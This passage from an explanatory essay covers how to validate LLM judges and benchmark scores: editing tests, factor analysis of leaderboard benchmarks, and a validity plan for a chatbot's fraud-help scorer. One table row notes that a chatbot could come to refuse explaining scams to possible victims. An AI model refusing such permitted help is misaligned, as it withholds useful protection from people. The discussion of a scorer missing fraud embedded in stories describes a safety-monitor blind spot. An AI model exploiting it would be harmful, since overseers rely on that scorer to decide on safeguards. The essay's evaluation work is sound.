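These figures don't establish how sensitive LLM judges are in general, because most of the seven are small or cheap models and all of them judged overclaiming, which can depend on a single word. The best judges of late 2026 may do much better, and the same seven may also do much better at detecting something more obvious, such as instructions for a scam.

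The reported *S* also leaves out length, the surface feature that has caused the most trouble for automated scorers. The researchers planned two controls that lengthened sentences, but the annotators' agreement on these was only 0.689 and 0.404, below the 0.75 they had required in advance. Some of the added phrases, such as "as is well known", made a new claim. Even after the researchers removed these phrases, one annotator still thought that a more precise description changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. Across all the sentences, the judges' grades correlated only weakly with length (0.025 to 0.114). This is somewhat reassuring, but judges normally score whole answers, which vary in length far more than single sentences.

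Chen and colleagues also predict that having several judges vote would raise *S* without raising *R*, but they have not tested this. The paper's abstract describes an effect of telling models to be accurate as well, but the study did not measure that effect.

They believe their study is the first to measure both whether a judge's scores fall when quality drops and whether they hold steady when it doesn't, but *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar test. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues built automated scorers for tasks such as simplifying sentences and planning trips, then used a language model to make some outputs worse and reword others without changing their quality. The scorers gave the worse version a lower score 81.0% to 97.8% of the time, depending on the task, and were more stable on the reworded versions than a random baseline.

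Those percentages are much higher than an average *R* of 0.319, but the two tests set very different standards. Ryan and colleagues counted any drop in score as a success, so random scores would succeed half the time, whereas Chen and colleagues required a very small edit to change the verdict. Ryan and colleagues also didn't have people check that the versions meant to be worse actually were. If the model that wrote those versions and the model that scored them treated the same features as signs of bad quality, the test results would look better than they should.

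An editing test still depends on how the people who confirm the edits define the construct, because they decide what counts as a change. If the fraud specialists did not consider false insurance claims to be fraud, they would reject an edit that added advice on filing one, and *R* would not reflect the scorer's failure to flag such advice. The test can show that a scorer responds to the difference the specialists have in mind, which agreement on ordinary answers cannot show.

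### Predicting other results

Researchers can also learn what a score measures by testing whether it predicts results that were not used to produce it. For example, ratings on the general scales predicted success on new tasks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) compared a test of prediction with a test of internal structure and found that they led to different conclusions about the same benchmarks.

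The data came from a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026. Four of its 12 benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or tasks that require several steps and tools. One of them, GDPval, compares models' work on professional assignments. Zhu tested whether these four measure anything beyond the general ability that the other benchmarks reflect. The leaderboard had enough scores for 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The main tests use only the 96 that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

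The structural test was a factor analysis of 12 benchmarks. One pattern accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of variation (one per benchmark), and the next accounted for 0.91. The second pattern did not count as a factor because a rule fixed in advance required more than 1.57, a level that random data of the same size rarely reach. General ability closely followed release date, so Zhu repeated the analysis with the effect of date removed. Again only one factor passed, and the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

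The rule was hard to satisfy, however, because the first factor left only 2.47 benchmarks' worth of variation unexplained, and a second would have had to explain 64% of that. The result is good evidence that one general factor dominates these scores, but it does little to rule out others. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. A test of broad knowledge also loaded mainly on that factor, so "economic ability" is a doubtful name for it.

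For the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, once using their plain average and once using three factors. On the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77.1% of the variation and the three factors explained 80.8%. With scores scaled to a variance of 1, the three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The gain was almost the same when each model appeared only once.

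This shows that the average misses something, but not that the missing part is economic. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by an average of 0.048, and each prediction for an economic benchmark could draw on the other three economic benchmarks. Some of the gain might appear even if the models differed in only one ability, because a plain average weights noisy and precise benchmarks equally, and the three factors could correct for that. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

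The two tests disagree because they check for different things. The structural test can show that a group of benchmarks shares enough variation of its own to stand out among the models tested. If it finds nothing, the group may still measure something distinct that is too weak to detect, or that varies little among those models. The predictive test can detect much smaller effects, but it doesn't identify their source. Zhu therefore recommends running both and stating which one a benchmark has passed.

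Both tests also use only scores from one leaderboard. A high GDPval score could fit a factor perfectly and be easy to predict from other benchmarks even if the model were no use in an office. Showing that the model is useful there would take evidence from real work, assessed in some other way. Many benchmarks lack even internal evidence. Zhu cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks, only 53.4% of which presented any evidence of construct validity.

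### A validity argument for the fraud scorer

Suppose the company wants to claim that its chatbot gives real help with fraud on about 12% of risky requests, and to use that figure to decide whether the chatbot needs stronger safeguards before release. The table lists the assumptions the company would have to make and how it could find out if one is wrong.

| Assumption | Test | Result that would count against it |
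|---|---|---|
| The scorer applies the rubric as the specialists do | Specialists label random samples of flagged and cleared answers without seeing the scorer's verdicts | Misses or false alarms that move the rate well away from 12% |
| The specialists apply the category consistently and correctly | Three specialists label the same answers separately, and fraud investigators check whether disputed instructions would work | One specialist is always stricter, or the majority clears instructions that would work |
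| The category covers help with fraud and nothing else | Investigators compare the rubric with closed fraud cases and with ordinary advice about scams | The rubric leaves out a common type of fraud, or counts warnings as help |
| The scorer responds to help with fraud and not to style | An editing test | *R* is hardly higher than 1 − *S* |
| The score reflects fraud in particular | A multitrait-multimethod test with other scorers and other harms | The chatbot's general willingness to comply explains the fraud score equally well |
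| The scorer works on other outputs | New labels for each new chatbot and for disguised requests | Error rates that differ clearly from the original ones |
| The 1,000 requests resemble the ones the claim is about | A comparison with a random sample of real risky requests | Common requests are missing, and adding them changes the rate |
| Acting on the score does more good than harm | A review of what changes after the company acts | The score falls because the chatbot now refuses to explain scams to possible victims |

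The scorer's 95% agreement with the specialists bears mainly on the first row.

An editing test would be especially useful here because it can check a suspected weakness on cases that would be rare in a random sample. The company could take 50 harmless answers that describe how a scam works, half plain explanations and half stories, and add a ready-to-send scam message to each. Suppose the scorer changes its verdict on 24 of the 25 explanations but 9 of the 25 stories. The overall *R* of 0.66 would hide the difference between 0.96 for explanations (95% interval about 0.80 to 0.99) and 0.36 for stories (about 0.20 to 0.55). Even this small test would show that the scorer often misses fraud in stories.

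The company would also need about 50 control edits. Added length should cause less trouble than it did with overclaiming, because a polite introduction doesn't make an answer more helpful to a fraudster. If edits passed the human check at the same rate as Chen and colleagues' edits, excluding the two kinds that added length, the company would have to write about 110 to end up with 100. Three specialists would then make about 330 judgments, compared with 600 to label the original 200 answers.

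Comparing the rubric with closed cases costs even less and should come first. If the comparison shows that the category leaves out insurance fraud, the company will have to change the rubric, and any labels it has already paid for will be less useful.

Outside results are the hardest evidence to collect. A comparison between chatbots would need many of them, because with only five, even a correlation of 0.85 between fraud scores and real fraud would not be statistically significant. The company could instead check whether accounts on one chatbot that received flagged answers were more likely to be involved in fraud that banks or the police later confirmed. The confirmation would have to be independent of the scorer, because investigators who examined only the flagged accounts would find fraud only there. The company should also check whether the fraud score predicts these cases better than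 a simple count of how often the chatbot complied with any harmful request. Even a positive result would not cover fraud that nobody reported.

### When plain agreement is enough

Few companies could afford every test in the table for every score, and most scores don't need them. Bennett, LaMar and Mazzeo (2025), in *Technology-Based Assessment*, say that how good a test has to be depends mainly on its purpose. They separate decisions with serious effects that are hard to reverse, such as admitting a student or licensing a professional, from choices about what to teach next, which a teacher can soon correct. A developer who uses a fraud scorer to pick the better of two draft instructions, and will test the winner again next week, can also soon correct a mistake, so agreement on a modest random sample is probably enough. A decision to release a chatbot to millions of people is closer to the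 serious, hard-to-reverse kind.

Agreement is also easier to obtain than the other evidence. Ryan and colleagues found that about 80 human ratings were enough to build their scorers, and that more ratings improved them little. But their method chooses and weights measures by how well they predict those ratings, so it can also select features that coincide with quality only by chance. They recommend that experts review the chosen measures and remove such features.

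Using more judges is another inexpensive option. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) says that comparing several human and LLM judges with other data can raise confidence in a finding but does not prove any one judge valid.

Agreement alone is most convincing when a criterion is so narrow that anyone can check a label by looking at the answer, such as whether a reply gives the emergency number or whether a summary states the size of the study. With such a criterion, what the experts label is nearly the same as what the score claims to measure. The scorer still needs testing on the kind of material it will score. Baltes and colleagues describe a study in which an LLM judged the quality of software requirements. It agreed moderately with experts on simple requirements but poorly on complex ones,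 so checking only the simple ones would have been misleading.

Agreement with practitioners across 326 decisions is good evidence that the judge in *L2-Bench* can apply the benchmark's teaching criteria, but it doesn't show that higher-scoring models teach better. Showing that would require measuring whether students learn more from those models.

The fraud company can use this by making a narrower claim. If it reported that 12% of the answers contained a deceptive message ready to send, specialists could check each label against the text, and a close match on a random sample would be nearly all the evidence it needed to defend the number. The company would no longer be claiming to know how much the chatbot helps fraudsters.
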